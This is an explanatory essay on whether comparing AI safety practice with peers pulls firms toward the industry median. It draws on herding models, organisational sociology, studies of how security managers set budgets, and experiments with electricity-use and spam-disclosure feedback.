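# Does benchmarking against peers push AI safety practice toward the industry median?

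## What it means to benchmark safety against peers

Peer benchmarking means judging an organisation's practice by comparing it with that of similar organisations. A bank might judge whether it spends enough on cybersecurity by looking at what other banks spend, and a hospital might compare its infection rate with the average for hospitals of its size. AI companies do something similar with their safety work. Many frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, South Korea's Naver and the Shanghai AI Lab.

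Benchmarking against peers could plausibly improve safety by showing lagging firms that they are behind and prompting them to catch up. It might also lead every firm to aim to be about as safe as the rest. The leaders would then see no reason to stay ahead, and the industry would settle around its median, however safe or unsafe that is. Both effects can occur in the same industry at the same time.

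### Relative and absolute standards

A relative standard, such as "at par with peers", sets requirements by reference to what others do. An absolute standard limits the risk that may remain, whatever others do. For example, it might require the yearly chance of a certain accident to stay below one in a million. Practice is adequate if it brings risk down to the level an absolute standard sets. A firm's practice can be adequate or inadequate whether the firm matches all its peers or trails them.

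Relative standards can be strict. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A builder therefore cannot justify a less safe railway by pointing to a worse one elsewhere.

Every relative standard also needs a reference group, the organisations used for comparison. A frontier developer could choose all thirteen organisations on the 2025 list, its three closest commercial rivals, or nuclear operators with decades of practice in handling rare disasters. The same safeguards would rate very differently against each group.

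Even once the peer group is chosen, "at par with peers" doesn't specify a level of safety. It could mean no worse than the weakest firm, level with the industry median, or level with the best firm. Sometimes the speaker has a fixed level of risk in mind and assumes that the peers have reached it. This last meaning is the easiest to miss, because comparing the firms with one another can't confirm that they have reached that level.

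### Five invented firms

Suppose five firms have safety scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and a score of 80 is adequate. The median is 50, the mean is 52, and one firm is adequate. The table shows how much the result of a single round of adjustment depends on the rule used.

| Rule | Scores afterwards | Median | Mean | Firms at 80 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms move halfway to the median | 35, 45, 50, 55, 70 | 50 | 51 | 0 |
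| Only firms below the median move halfway to it | 35, 45, 50, 60, 90 | 50 | 56 | 1 |
| All firms move halfway to the best firm | 55, 65, 70, 75, 90 | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| All firms move halfway to the weakest firm | 20, 30, 35, 40, 55 | 35 | 36 | 0 |
| All firms move halfway to a target 10% above the median | 37.5, 47.5, 52.5, 57.5, 72.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 0 |
| Firms below 80 move halfway to 80 | 50, 60, 65, 70, 90 | 65 | 67 | 1 |

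When every firm closes half its distance to the median, the gap between top and bottom shrinks from 70 points to 35. The median stays the same and the mean hardly moves, so someone who tracked only those averages would miss that the one adequate firm is no longer adequate. Whether the industry has become more dangerous depends on where the harm comes from. If most accidents happen at the worst firm, its rise from 20 to 35 could prevent more harm than the leader's fall from 90 to 70 causes. If safety depends on at least one firm having strong protection that others can learn from, the industry has become more dangerous.

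Under the second, more hopeful rule, the laggards improve, no firm gets worse, and the mean rises to 56. Still, only one firm is adequate, because the median itself was inadequate.

Aiming at the best firm works much better, and a second round would bring three of the five firms to 80 or above. Aiming 10% above the median works slowly. The median firm moves halfway to that target each round, a gain of 5%, so the median passes 80 only in the tenth round. No firm is adequate in the nine rounds before that, because the leader has also dropped below 80. The calculation also assumes that the threshold for adequate practice stays at 80. If the products grow more dangerous in the meantime, reaching it will take longer.

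The median also depends on which firms are in the reference group. It becomes 55 if the group excludes the firm at 20, and 45 if it excludes the firm at 90 instead, even though no firm has changed its practices.

Safety practice has many parts, and a single score doesn't show how a firm does on each. Firms' published documents may become more similar while their actual safeguards become less similar, or the reverse.

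### Why firms compare at all

If an absolute standard is what counts, firms could in principle ignore one another, but they would have to measure their own risk, which is difficult. The usual formula for security risk multiplies the likelihood of a loss by its cost. *To Calculate or To Follow Others* (Shao, Siponen and Pahnila, 2019) explains why managers struggle to apply it. Spending on information security brings in no revenue. Its return is the breaches it prevents, and there are no reliable actuarial statistics for estimating their number. The risk of AI catastrophes is even harder to estimate because they are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence about them. Williams and colleagues therefore regard the absolute risk of a model as difficult to quantify. A comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain, which is one reason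 developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline.

Firms can also learn from their peers. Another firm's decision to adopt a safeguard may reflect tests or incidents that outsiders never hear about, and it would be foolish to ignore it. But economists who study investors have found a problem with learning from others' decisions. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a simple case in which several people decide in turn whether to invest. Each has a private hint that is right somewhat more often than not, and each can see what earlier people did but not their hints.

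Angela goes first and follows her hint. Bob follows his if it agrees with Angela's choice. If it conflicts, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both invest. Claire can infer that Angela's hint was good and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own hint is bad, the evidence from their choices outweighs it, so she invests regardless. David therefore learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and invests too, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade.

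Cascades form quickly and are often wrong. Even when people have very poor hints, the chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have chosen is above 93%. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the 45% for a person deciding alone. A hundred matching decisions may rest on the judgement of two people. A little new public information can also reverse a cascade.

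In a stock market, prices move as people buy, and in the simplest version of the model this stops a cascade from starting. Safeguards have no such price, so the version without one seems to fit them better. Bikhchandani and Sharma also show that if the second to tenth people all acted on their own hints, the other ninety would choose with far better information. By the same logic, a firm that tests its own safeguards and acts on the result, even against common practice, helps its peers, though it also bears the disadvantages of being different.

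### Reputational herding

Herding means following others' decisions while setting aside one's own information. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who herd because they want to look able, unlike people in a cascade, who herd because they want to be right. Herding is rational for these managers even though it wastes information that society could use.

Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment, which will turn out well or badly. Each receives a private signal about the outcome. The signal is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Once the outcome is known, employers use it and both decisions to revise their opinion of each manager, and the managers care only about that opinion.

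The model also assumes that smart managers tend to receive the same signal, while dumb managers' signals are independent. Agreement between two managers therefore suggests that they are smart, even when both turn out to be wrong, because smart managers can receive the same misleading signal.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose half of all managers are smart, and good and bad investments are equally common. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb manager's 50%, and two smart managers always see the same signal. The first manager has invested, and the second has a bad signal. The two signals cancel, so the second manager puts the chance of success at one half.

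Suppose she follows her own signal and declines, and employers take both decisions at face value. They will think her 53% likely to be smart if she proves right and 13% if she proves wrong, for an average of 33%. If she copies, the figures are 65% when both managers are right and 46% when both are wrong, for an average of about 56%. Employers who see through the copying will learn nothing from it and keep their original estimate of 50%, which is still higher than 33%, so she copies. Most of the difference comes from how employers judge mistakes, since they rate a manager 46% likely to be smart when both managers are wrong, but only 13% when she alone is wrong.

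The incentive to herd is more general than Scharfstein and Stein suggested. They thought that it depended on smart managers seeing similar signals, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in the special case where a signal tells a manager nothing about her own ability. That case requires z = αp + (1 − α)q, where p is the chance that a smart manager sees a good signal before a good outcome, q is the same chance before a bad outcome, z is a dumb manager's chance in either case, and α is the share of good outcomes. The invented numbers satisfy this condition, since 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2. When it fails, the second manager may herd even if the signals are independent, and herding is certain to appear in a long enough line of managers.

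The model applies fairly well to safety. In the model, employers always see the result of a decision and can judge by it, but a security chief or an AI safety team may go years without a clear result. Shao and colleagues argue that when nobody can tell whether a decision worked, deciding as others do becomes the safer way to protect a reputation. An executive who spends more on safety than competitors do and has no accidents cannot easily show that the extra spending made a difference.

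Researchers disagree about who herds most. Shao and colleagues expect managers with good reputations to follow others more, because they have more to lose, and their survey of Finnish organisations fits that view. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later study of stock analysts, compares award winners with runners-up of similar ability. It supports the opposite conclusion, that people with high reputations herd less because they have more confidence in their own information and their reputation partly protects them if things go badly. In the five-firm example, the two views differ on whether the firm at 90 stays there or falls.

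Paying people according to how they compare with their peers can also make them act more alike. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Maug and Naik in which a fund manager earns less when a benchmark group does better, so she shifts her portfolio towards the group's. An employer who cannot observe effort may still have good reason to write such a contract, because rewarding the manager for doing better than others in the same conditions can make her work harder.

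### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists reached a related conclusion without any calculation of reputations. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field are so alike, and named three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure is imitation. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train alike and carry their habits from one employer to the next. Powell (2023), in a lecture of the same title, expected imitation to take hold in a well-structured field where success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Safety against rare disasters fits that description closely. He also drew attention to reference groups, and to when organisations "look up" and when they "look across".

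One of the pair's cases was WNET, a public television station in New York that faced deep budget cuts. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how consultants advised the station to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. The theory explains why organisations become alike, but not whether the practices they adopt are good. A profession with demanding norms could spread good safeguards in the same way that consultants brought a top-down structure to WNET.

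### Three questions for the evidence

If comparison with peers is pulling firms toward the middle, their practices must become more similar, but that similarity doesn't show that comparison caused it. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish intentional herding from "spurious" herding, in which similar organisations respond separately to the same facts. For example, if ten companies fix the same software flaw in the same week, they may all have read the same warning.

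To tell whether benchmarking pulls firms toward the median, we need to know whether those above it fall as well as whether those below it rise. The first two rules in the table both narrow the spread and leave the median at 50. They differ only in what happens to the firms at 60 and 90, so we cannot distinguish them using evidence about laggards alone.

Comparing AI firms with one another doesn't show whether their safety practices are adequate. Judging that requires an estimate of the risk itself, and firms turned to their peers in large part because such an estimate is hard to make.

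## How security managers use peer practice when they set budgets

Every year, cybersecurity managers have to propose a budget without knowing how many breaches it will prevent. In a large firm the job usually falls to the chief information security officer, or CISO. Comparison with other firms is one of the few aids available, and it seems to be common. According to an undated item in Security Magazine, 91% of CISOs, chief information officers and senior security managers use peer benchmarking data, though they use different methods and measure themselves against different standards. The figure doesn't measure how much the comparison affects the way they allocate their budgets.

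### What firms compare, and for whom

The simplest measure is security spending as a share of the IT budget. It lets a small bank compare itself with a large one, but it can rise even when security spending doesn't. A firm that spends $8 million on security out of a $100 million IT budget has a share of 8%. If it cuts the IT budget to $80 million and still spends $8 million on security, its share rises to 10% and it looks more careful than before.

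Firms can also compare staffing, such as security staff per thousand employees, but outsourcing distorts the comparison because outside workers don't appear on the firm's payroll. Learmount's *Beyond the Firewall*, a 2026 Cambridge Judge Business School report based on 23 interviews, found that many mid-size firms hire outside companies to monitor their networks.

A maturity score measures how fully a firm has implemented a set of recommended controls. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, interviewed 16 current and former American CISOs, nine of whom used a formal maturity model. A popular choice is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which leaves the scoring to its users. One CISO scored each subcategory and combined the results, while another weighted the controls by importance and completeness. Two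 firms with identical safeguards could therefore report different scores.

Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard sell security ratings based on what outsiders can observe, such as badly configured networks or spam coming from a firm's computers. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues cite research in which such crude measures predicted later data breaches. But one CISO in the American study complained that services for vetting suppliers produce huge numbers of false alarms.

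Much of the demand for evidence of a firm's security practices comes from outside the security team. Insurers ask about a firm's controls before they price a policy, and some customers won't sign a contract without a certificate. One CISO told Ruth and colleagues that the company was certified to handle payment cards, although it held no card numbers, because customers wanted the certificate for their own audits. Several CISOs also found it easier to argue for a budget by pointing to gaps in their maturity scores than by discussing a risk register.

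### Why spending is a poor measure of protection

Some firms have no clear figure for their security spending. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. One couldn't estimate his security budget because his firm treated security as part of the cost of doing business. A security executive at another firm had no budget and paid for projects out of overheads. Both firms would appear in a benchmark as spending little or nothing.

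Spending more can also fail to improve protection. A participant in the American study described firms that install a tool badly and then buy another to make up for it, which raises their spending each time.

Firms also differ in how much they stand to lose. Shao and colleagues describe an influential model by the economists Gordon and Loeb, in which the best level of spending is always below 40% of the potential loss and doesn't necessarily rise with a system's vulnerability. The same budget is unlikely to suit two firms of the same size if one stands to lose much more than the other.

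The most serious difficulty is that firms often spend more on security because attackers have already struck, so in the raw data more security seems to go with more attacks. For example, a 2017 study by Angst and colleagues found that US hospitals investing more in security were more likely to have had a breach.

Gandal and colleagues tried to correct for this with an official Israeli survey. They studied 993 firms that knew of a government security directive, and recorded which of 20 controls each firm had. In the previous twelve months, 46% of the firms had dealt with an actual or attempted attack. At first, firms with more controls appeared to have more incidents. The researchers then took into account whether each firm said it had fully implemented the directive, which the government had issued in 2017, well before the incidents. Firms that had done so were more likely to have had their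 controls in place beforehand.

With this correction, the relationship reversed. Among the firms most exposed to attack, having all six basic controls, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The method assumes that implementing the directive reduced incidents only through the controls. If the firms that implemented it were also better run in other ways, the estimate overstates the controls' effect.

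Benchmarks based on a peer group's average security spending include firms that are recovering from a breach. A firm may therefore rank high in spending because it is well protected or because it was recently breached.

### What comparison does in a boardroom

Board directors have to judge a CISO's work, but few of them know cybersecurity. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 directors, five of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 executives and consultants who work with boards. A separate check of 1,000 randomly chosen American public companies found that fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with that expertise.

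According to the experts in that study, directors without expertise tend to ask broad questions such as "How are we doing?" or, after an attack in the news, "Could that happen to us?" One CISO told Learmount that his board asked only "are we green or red?", and another said that directors asked how many software patches the team had installed last month. None of these examples is a direct question about how the firm compares with others. But "green" needs a definition, and CISOs told Learmount that their boards had never written down how much cyber risk they would accept. Without such a limit, a board can easily take being like other firms as a sign that all is well.

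One director in the study, asked about a board with no cybersecurity expert, said that the board was no "different than anybody else" and had "adequate coverage". The same director thought that companies would spend almost any amount to "check the box", often without understanding how much risk they were removing. If that is true of companies in general, being similar to them is weak evidence that a company is well protected. Another director described boards as trying to "keep pace" with their peers.

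The CISO often has a large influence on the standard the board uses to judge security. Some CISOs told their boards what a good security programme looks like or which maturity level to aim for, and one gave the board a list of questions to ask. A CISO in that position could choose strong peers for comparison when asking for money and weak ones when reporting on results. The interviews don't document this, but they suggest that CISOs slant their reports. In a supplementary survey of 33 CISOs, the median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter what they tell the board to make themselves or their superiors look better. Only 2% of those invited replied, so this figure is very rough.

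A standard of comparison can also expose weaknesses when someone involved knows how to use it. One expert director asked for an independent review of a company's security. The company's CISO said that without this push it might never have adopted its maturity model, and called it "one of the better things that happened to us".

Expert directors have an obvious interest in saying that expertise matters, but the executives and consultants mostly agreed with them. Of the 16 executives and consultants whose views the researchers classified, 12 thought that a board needs expertise to oversee cybersecurity well, compared with five of 15 nonexpert directors. The study recorded opinions and did not measure breaches.

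### A survey of Finnish security managers

Shao and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,042 Finnish companies to measure herding among security managers, and got 106 usable replies. Managers rated their own reputation, their ability to predict the benefits of a security management standard, and how fully their organisation applied it. They also rated how far they had set aside their own preferences when deciding to use the standard, which the researchers call discounting one's own information.

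The researchers then estimated how strongly each answer was related to the others. A coefficient of 0.82 in the table means that, other things equal, a manager who scores one standard deviation higher on the first measure scores 0.82 standard deviations higher on the second.

| First measure | Second measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Discounting own information | 0.82 |
| Ability to predict benefits | Discounting own information | −0.39 |
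| Discounting own information | Use of the standard | 0.36 |
| Ability to predict benefits | Use of the standard | 0.63 |
| Legal or regulatory requirement | Use of the standard | 0.14 |

Managers who thought they had a good reputation were more willing to discount their own information, and those who discounted it applied the standard more fully. If discounting reflects herding, then managers who herded more also did more about security. In the Israeli results, having more controls reduced incidents, which gives some reason to think that doing more would protect a firm.

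The survey may not have measured herding, because none of its questions mentioned other companies. A manager scored high on discounting by agreeing with statements such as "It is not my own preferences that select this information security management standard." Someone whose employer, customers or government had required the standard could agree just as readily. The researchers' checks on their scales, which approximate simple correlations, support this doubt, since discounting is more closely related to legal requirements (0.54) than to reputation (0.39). The 0.82 appears only after the model adjusts for ability.

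The survey has other limitations. About nine in ten companies didn't provide a usable reply, and those that did may take security more seriously than the rest. A single survey can't show whether the discounting or the use of the standard came first. The survey also measured how fully a company applied a standard, which may have little to do with how much it spent.

### Executives who thought their peers spent too little

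Moore and colleagues asked executives to rank their top three ways of setting priorities from a list that included "what peers are doing". "Industry best practices" was the most popular choice, followed by formal frameworks such as NIST's. "What peers are doing" came last, behind gut feeling. IBM paid for the study and found most of the participants, 31 of whom worked for American organisations.

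Some of these executives clearly resisted copying their peers, even allowing that people may not like to admit that they copy. When managers at one firm asked for biometric security because everyone else was adopting it, the CISO refused because he thought it would stop no attacks and would raise help desk costs. Another CISO avoided meetings with his peers so that their thinking wouldn't limit his own.

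Peers had much more influence on the choice of products. When asked what information helped most in choosing between security tools, the executives most often named feedback from peers, and nearly all the American CISOs belonged to a group where they could get it. Asking peers about products is more sensible than copying their budgets, because a peer who has used a product can say whether it works.

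The executives also had a low opinion of their peers' budgets. While 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, only 7% thought so of their peers. 64% said their peers spent too little, and 29% said they spent in the wrong areas, an answer the interviewers hadn't offered. Moore and colleagues don't report how many people answered, and the percentages for peers could come from as few as 14 replies.

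These opinions are hard to reconcile. If the executives judged their own firms fairly and their peers resembled them, they should have approved of their peers' spending about as often as their own. IBM's contacts may have been better than average, or the executives may have read about other firms' breaches in the news without seeing those firms' budgets. Chief executives seem to view their business partners similarly. In a survey that Learmount cites, 58% thought their partners and suppliers were less resilient to cyberattacks than their own organisation.

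An executive who believes that peers underspend has no good reason to aim for their average. Doing so would be like aiming for the median of 50 in the five-firm example, where adequate practice starts at 80. The average may still be useful in an argument, since a firm that spends less than even these peers has a strong case for a bigger budget. But at a firm that spends more, the finance department may use the same number to refuse an increase. Used this way, the benchmark would raise spending at firms below the average and restrain it at firms above, even though the people using it believed the average was too low.

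### Whether best-practice lists are peer comparison under another name

Most of the executives who chose "industry best practices" meant a fairly simple list of controls, such as the Top 20 from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Such a list draws on the industry's experience, so using it somewhat resembles peer comparison. But its requirements stay the same if other firms start doing less, and they can go well beyond common practice. Shao and colleagues give the example of an international standard that recommends security training for employees. In 2014, only 51% of companies in one survey had a training and awareness programme, so a firm following the standard would have been ahead of almost half of them.

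A list of controls isn't an absolute standard either, because it doesn't limit the risk that remains once they are in place. A financial regulator complained to Learmount that boards sometimes treat frameworks "like a talisman", as if meeting the standard made them safe. One organisation in Moore and colleagues' study often skipped the ten largest risks its framework identified and worked on the eleventh, which its security team considered the most important.

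A firm that scores itself against a list of controls is still relying on peer comparison if it then asks what score is normal for its industry. Even if the controls are demanding, the firm is again treating common practice as good enough.

### Whether budgets are converging

None of these studies follows the same firms' budgets over several years, records which peers each firm looked at, or has budget figures for 2025 or 2026. They therefore can't show whether security budgets are clustering now, or whether comparison with peers contributes to it.

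In the interviews by Moore and colleagues, 88% of participants said their security budget had grown, and the rest said it had stayed the same. Executives mostly attributed management's new interest in security to widely reported breaches, especially one at the health insurer Anthem. This looks like the "spurious" herding described earlier, in which firms respond separately to the same news. Since nobody reported a cut, if benchmarking held back the leaders, it could only have slowed their budget growth, which the study didn't measure.

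The same interviews showed similar methods across industries in the United States but widely varying approaches elsewhere. A typical US CISO combined the NIST framework with an international standard and reported to a committee of senior executives. Firms could end up with similar methods without looking at their rivals if insurers, customers and regulators ask them for the same controls.

The Israeli survey is the best evidence of how much protection differs between firms. Firms had about 15 of the 20 controls on average, with a standard deviation of about four, so many were well above or below the average. Because the law required firms to answer, 81% of those surveyed did. Repeating the survey could show whether the differences are shrinking, and whether that is because weaker firms are adding controls or stronger firms are dropping them.

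One CISO interviewed by Ruth and colleagues said that a firm scoring five out of five on security was probably spending too much and might be getting in the way of its own business. This hints at why leaders might ease off, but these concerns about spending and disruption would apply whatever the firm's peers were doing.

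## Experiments that told people and organisations how they compare

Researchers can study the effects of comparison by telling some people how they compare with others, leaving the rest uninformed, and seeing what each group does. Surveys of security managers can't show these effects. The best-known experiment to follow people both above and below the average was about household electricity use. Later experiments applied similar ideas to the security of organisations' computers.

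### Messages on doors in California

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, studied 290 households in San Marcos, California, three of which later withdrew. They read each household's electricity meter to measure its usual consumption, then hung a message on its door and another a week later. Each message gave the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average and tips on saving electricity. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face, which was happy if they had used less than average and sad if they had used more.

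The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

| Starting use | Message | Households | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 64 | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 79 | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 63 | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 81 | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

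In the group that got no face, heavy users cut back and light users used more. The heavy users together saved about 78 kilowatt-hours a day and the light users added about 70, so average daily use per household fell only from 15.34 to 15.29 kilowatt-hours. The gap between heavy and light users shrank by almost a fifth, much as it does in the five-firm example when every firm moves toward the median.

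When the message included a face, heavy users still cut back, and the small rise among light users could easily have been due to chance. Average use across these households fell by about 4%. The two groups of light users still differed over the three weeks after the second message, when use was up by 0.98 kilowatt-hours a day among those who got no happy face and by 0.10 among those who did.

Psychologists call information about what people usually do a descriptive norm, and information about what they approve of an injunctive norm. A household that uses less than average, and is told only the average, may conclude that it has been limiting its use for no reason. The happy face also signals approval of using less than the neighbours.

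Every group in the experiment received a message, so the comparison may not have caused all of the movement. A family that was away for part of the first measurement period would look like a light user and then use more once it came home. Households with unusually high first readings would also tend to use less later. This is called regression to the mean. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) describes two follow-up experiments, both with control groups, on how much fruit and unhealthy snack food students ate. Telling students how they compared did not change what they ate. Eating habits may respond differently from electricity use, but the result makes it harder to treat the first two rows of the table as proof that comparison moves both high and low users toward the middle.

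Regression to the mean can't explain why light users who received a happy face behaved differently from those who didn't, because the researchers assigned the faces at random. But the evidence for that difference is only moderately strong. The difference was 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week, which the published figures imply is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). Over the later three weeks it was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, or about twice its standard error, which is stronger evidence.

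### Home energy reports

The company Opower turned the idea into a commercial product, a letter that compares a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) evaluated a trial in Minnesota that randomly assigned about half of 78,492 households to receive the letters. Each letter compared the household's use over the past year with that of its hundred nearest neighbours in houses of similar size, showing both the neighbours' average and the level that only the lowest-using fifth stayed below. Low and moderate users also saw "Great" or "Good" and smiley faces, which Opower had added to stop light users from increasing their use. Monthly letters cut electricity use by about 2% relative to the control group.

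Allcott (2011), a larger study also titled *Social norms and energy conservation*, found the same average saving across 600,000 households. A short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would produce about the same saving. On average, the tenth of households that had used the most electricity cut their use by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3% rather than drifting upward. Regression to the mean doesn't account for the result, because a control group received no letters.

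Allcott found that the words of approval made no significant difference, so something else in the letters may have kept light users from using more energy. For example, the figure for the most frugal fifth gave many of them a target better than the average. The letters also contained energy-saving tips chosen for each household. Every household in the Minnesota trial that got letters got both the comparison and the tips, so Allcott cautioned that the trial couldn't show whether the comparison, rather than the tips, produced the savings.

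An average can also hide households that increased their use. In a retrospective that reuses the title *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe Costa and Kahn's reanalysis of Opower data. Energy use rose after the letters among politically conservative households that used more than their neighbours, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households saw conservation as the norm of a group they wanted to distance themselves from. If so, people move toward a reference group's norm only when they accept the group as their own.

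### Publishing the worst senders of spam

Most spam comes from computers that criminals control without their owners' knowledge, so a large volume of outgoing spam is a sign that an organisation's security is weak. Anti-spam services can estimate this volume from outside the organisation by setting traps across the internet. Spam mostly harms the people who receive it, so the organisation whose computers send it has little reason to spend money on stopping it.

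Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, tested whether naming the networks that sent the most spam would reduce it. Starting in May 2011, they published a monthly list of the ten worst networks in the United States, and over the next two months they added lists for Canada, Belgium and Turkey. They kept the same records for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran but didn't publish them. The study covered 1,718 networks in the eight countries. After adjusting for each network's size and earlier spam, the researchers estimated that networks in the four countries with public lists sent 15.9% less spam than they would have without the lists.

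The chief security officer of one American medical centre told the researchers that when it came top of the list, the staff found a user whose account had sent thousands of spam messages. The spam stopped once the user changed her password. The listing put pressure on the centre, but the staff also learned from it about a problem they hadn't noticed.

The 16% figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers chose the four countries because they expected to attract attention there, so the assignment wasn't random, and networks in those countries were already sending only about half as much spam. Spam was also falling everywhere, partly because Microsoft and others shut down the largest known network of hijacked computers in 2011. It fell by an average of 55% in the countries with lists and 46% in those without. The Netherlands had no list, yet its spam fell by 71%, more than in any country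 that had one. Adjusting for size and earlier spam shrinks the estimated effect by about four-fifths, while a calculation using the logarithm of spam volume would imply a fall of more than 90% if taken literally. All the estimates point to a reduction in spam, but its size is very uncertain.

The estimated reduction was larger for networks that had been sending more, growing by about 25 messages for every 100 a network had been sending each month. For a network that had sent none, the same calculation gives an increase of about 10,700 messages a month, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. It is the closest the study comes to testing whether the best performers got worse, and it is inconclusive.

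### Why a very bad top offender may help everyone else relax

Tang and colleagues also checked whether networks responded to the particular numbers on the lists. The more spam the top offender sent, the less likely other networks were to reduce their own, but the amount sent by the tenth-ranked network made no detectable difference.

The researchers explain this with social comparison theory, which holds that people judge themselves against others and try to close any gap they find. Suppose a network sends 50,000 spam messages a month. That looks respectable if the worst network in the country sends five million, but if the worst sends 60,000, the network is near the top of the list and has good reason to act. A list of the worst offenders may therefore lead networks to measure themselves against the worst performer, and to feel less pressure to improve when it is far worse than they are.

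However, the estimated effect is small. An extra million messages from the top offender goes with only about 200 more from each of the other networks, while the lists' overall effect in the same calculation is a reduction of about 24,600. A simpler explanation is that a new wave of infections could raise spam at the top offender and other networks at once. The calculation also appears to include the top offenders, so their own spam would be on both sides of the comparison. The finding is a plausible warning about lists of bad performers, but weak evidence that they backfire.

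### Private and public reports to American organisations

Later experiments assigned organisations at random. In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (2016), He, Lee and colleagues prepared security reports for 7,919 US organisations, based on how each one's outgoing spam compared with that of others in its industry. They sent some organisations their reports privately and made the reports on others public.

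The reports reduced spam when the researchers combined them with publicity, and the reduction came from organisations that had been sending a lot. In their summary of the results, He and colleagues don't credit private reports with any reduction. This suggests that reputation matters and that learning about the problem may not be enough, though it doesn't show that private reports do nothing. In McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, calls for a government-backed body that would monitor businesses and tell the public which were worst.

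He and colleagues also found significant peer effects within industries after the experiment, meaning that an organisation's spam depended partly on what others in its industry did. Peer effects can spread good or bad practice, so this finding alone doesn't show that practice improved overall. If organisations in the control group, which received no reports, reduced their spam because their peers did, the difference between the groups understates the reports' effect.

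### Reports to firms in Asia

A second randomised trial covered 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, assigned 631 of them to receive emails in July, September and November 2017. Each email gave the firm's spam and phishing figures, its rank among its peers and a link to a website where anyone could look up its record. The emails reached 565 firms, about four in ten of which opened one. The trial had no group that received only private reports, so it can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the information.

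On the larger of two spam records, the treated firms' outgoing spam fell by roughly 13% relative to the matched control firms. The smaller record showed almost no change. Among firms that sent spam before the trial, the reduction on the larger record was roughly 35%. Firms with no recorded spam couldn't improve on this measure, so the study provides better evidence on whether firms with a spam problem improved than on whether firms without one stayed careful.

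An earlier analysis of the trial, *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), found larger reductions among firms that opened the emails and even larger ones among firms that visited the website. This could be because firms that take security seriously are more likely to open the emails. But we would also expect this pattern if the reports worked, because a firm has to read a report to act on it.

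Treated firms also rose in their country's security ranking, but rank is relative, so this shows only that they did better than other firms. The fall in spam is the evidence that they improved.

The effect may not have lasted. Spam was clearly lower after each of the first two emails, but the third made little detectable difference. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that firms had stopped paying attention, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Households seem to lose interest more slowly. In Minnesota, families that got a letter only once a quarter lost almost half the saving before the next one arrived. But after two years of regular letters, the change became a habit for many. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year once the letters stopped.

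### Why phishing sites were harder to shift

A phishing site is a fake web page that tricks visitors into handing over passwords or bank details. The Asian reports listed how many such sites each firm hosted, but had no significant overall effect on the number. This may be partly because only 124 firms hosted a phishing site in any month of the study, which was too few for a sensitive test.

The incentives also differ. A firm whose computers send spam probably has malicious software on its own machines, which may also be able to steal its data. A web-hosting company with a phishing site on its servers may only have a criminal as a paying customer. The site's victims are strangers to the company, and many hosting contracts make customers responsible for what they put online. Zhuang and colleagues add that weak phishing laws leave hosts with little risk of liability, and that some hosts prefer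 not to police their customers' content.

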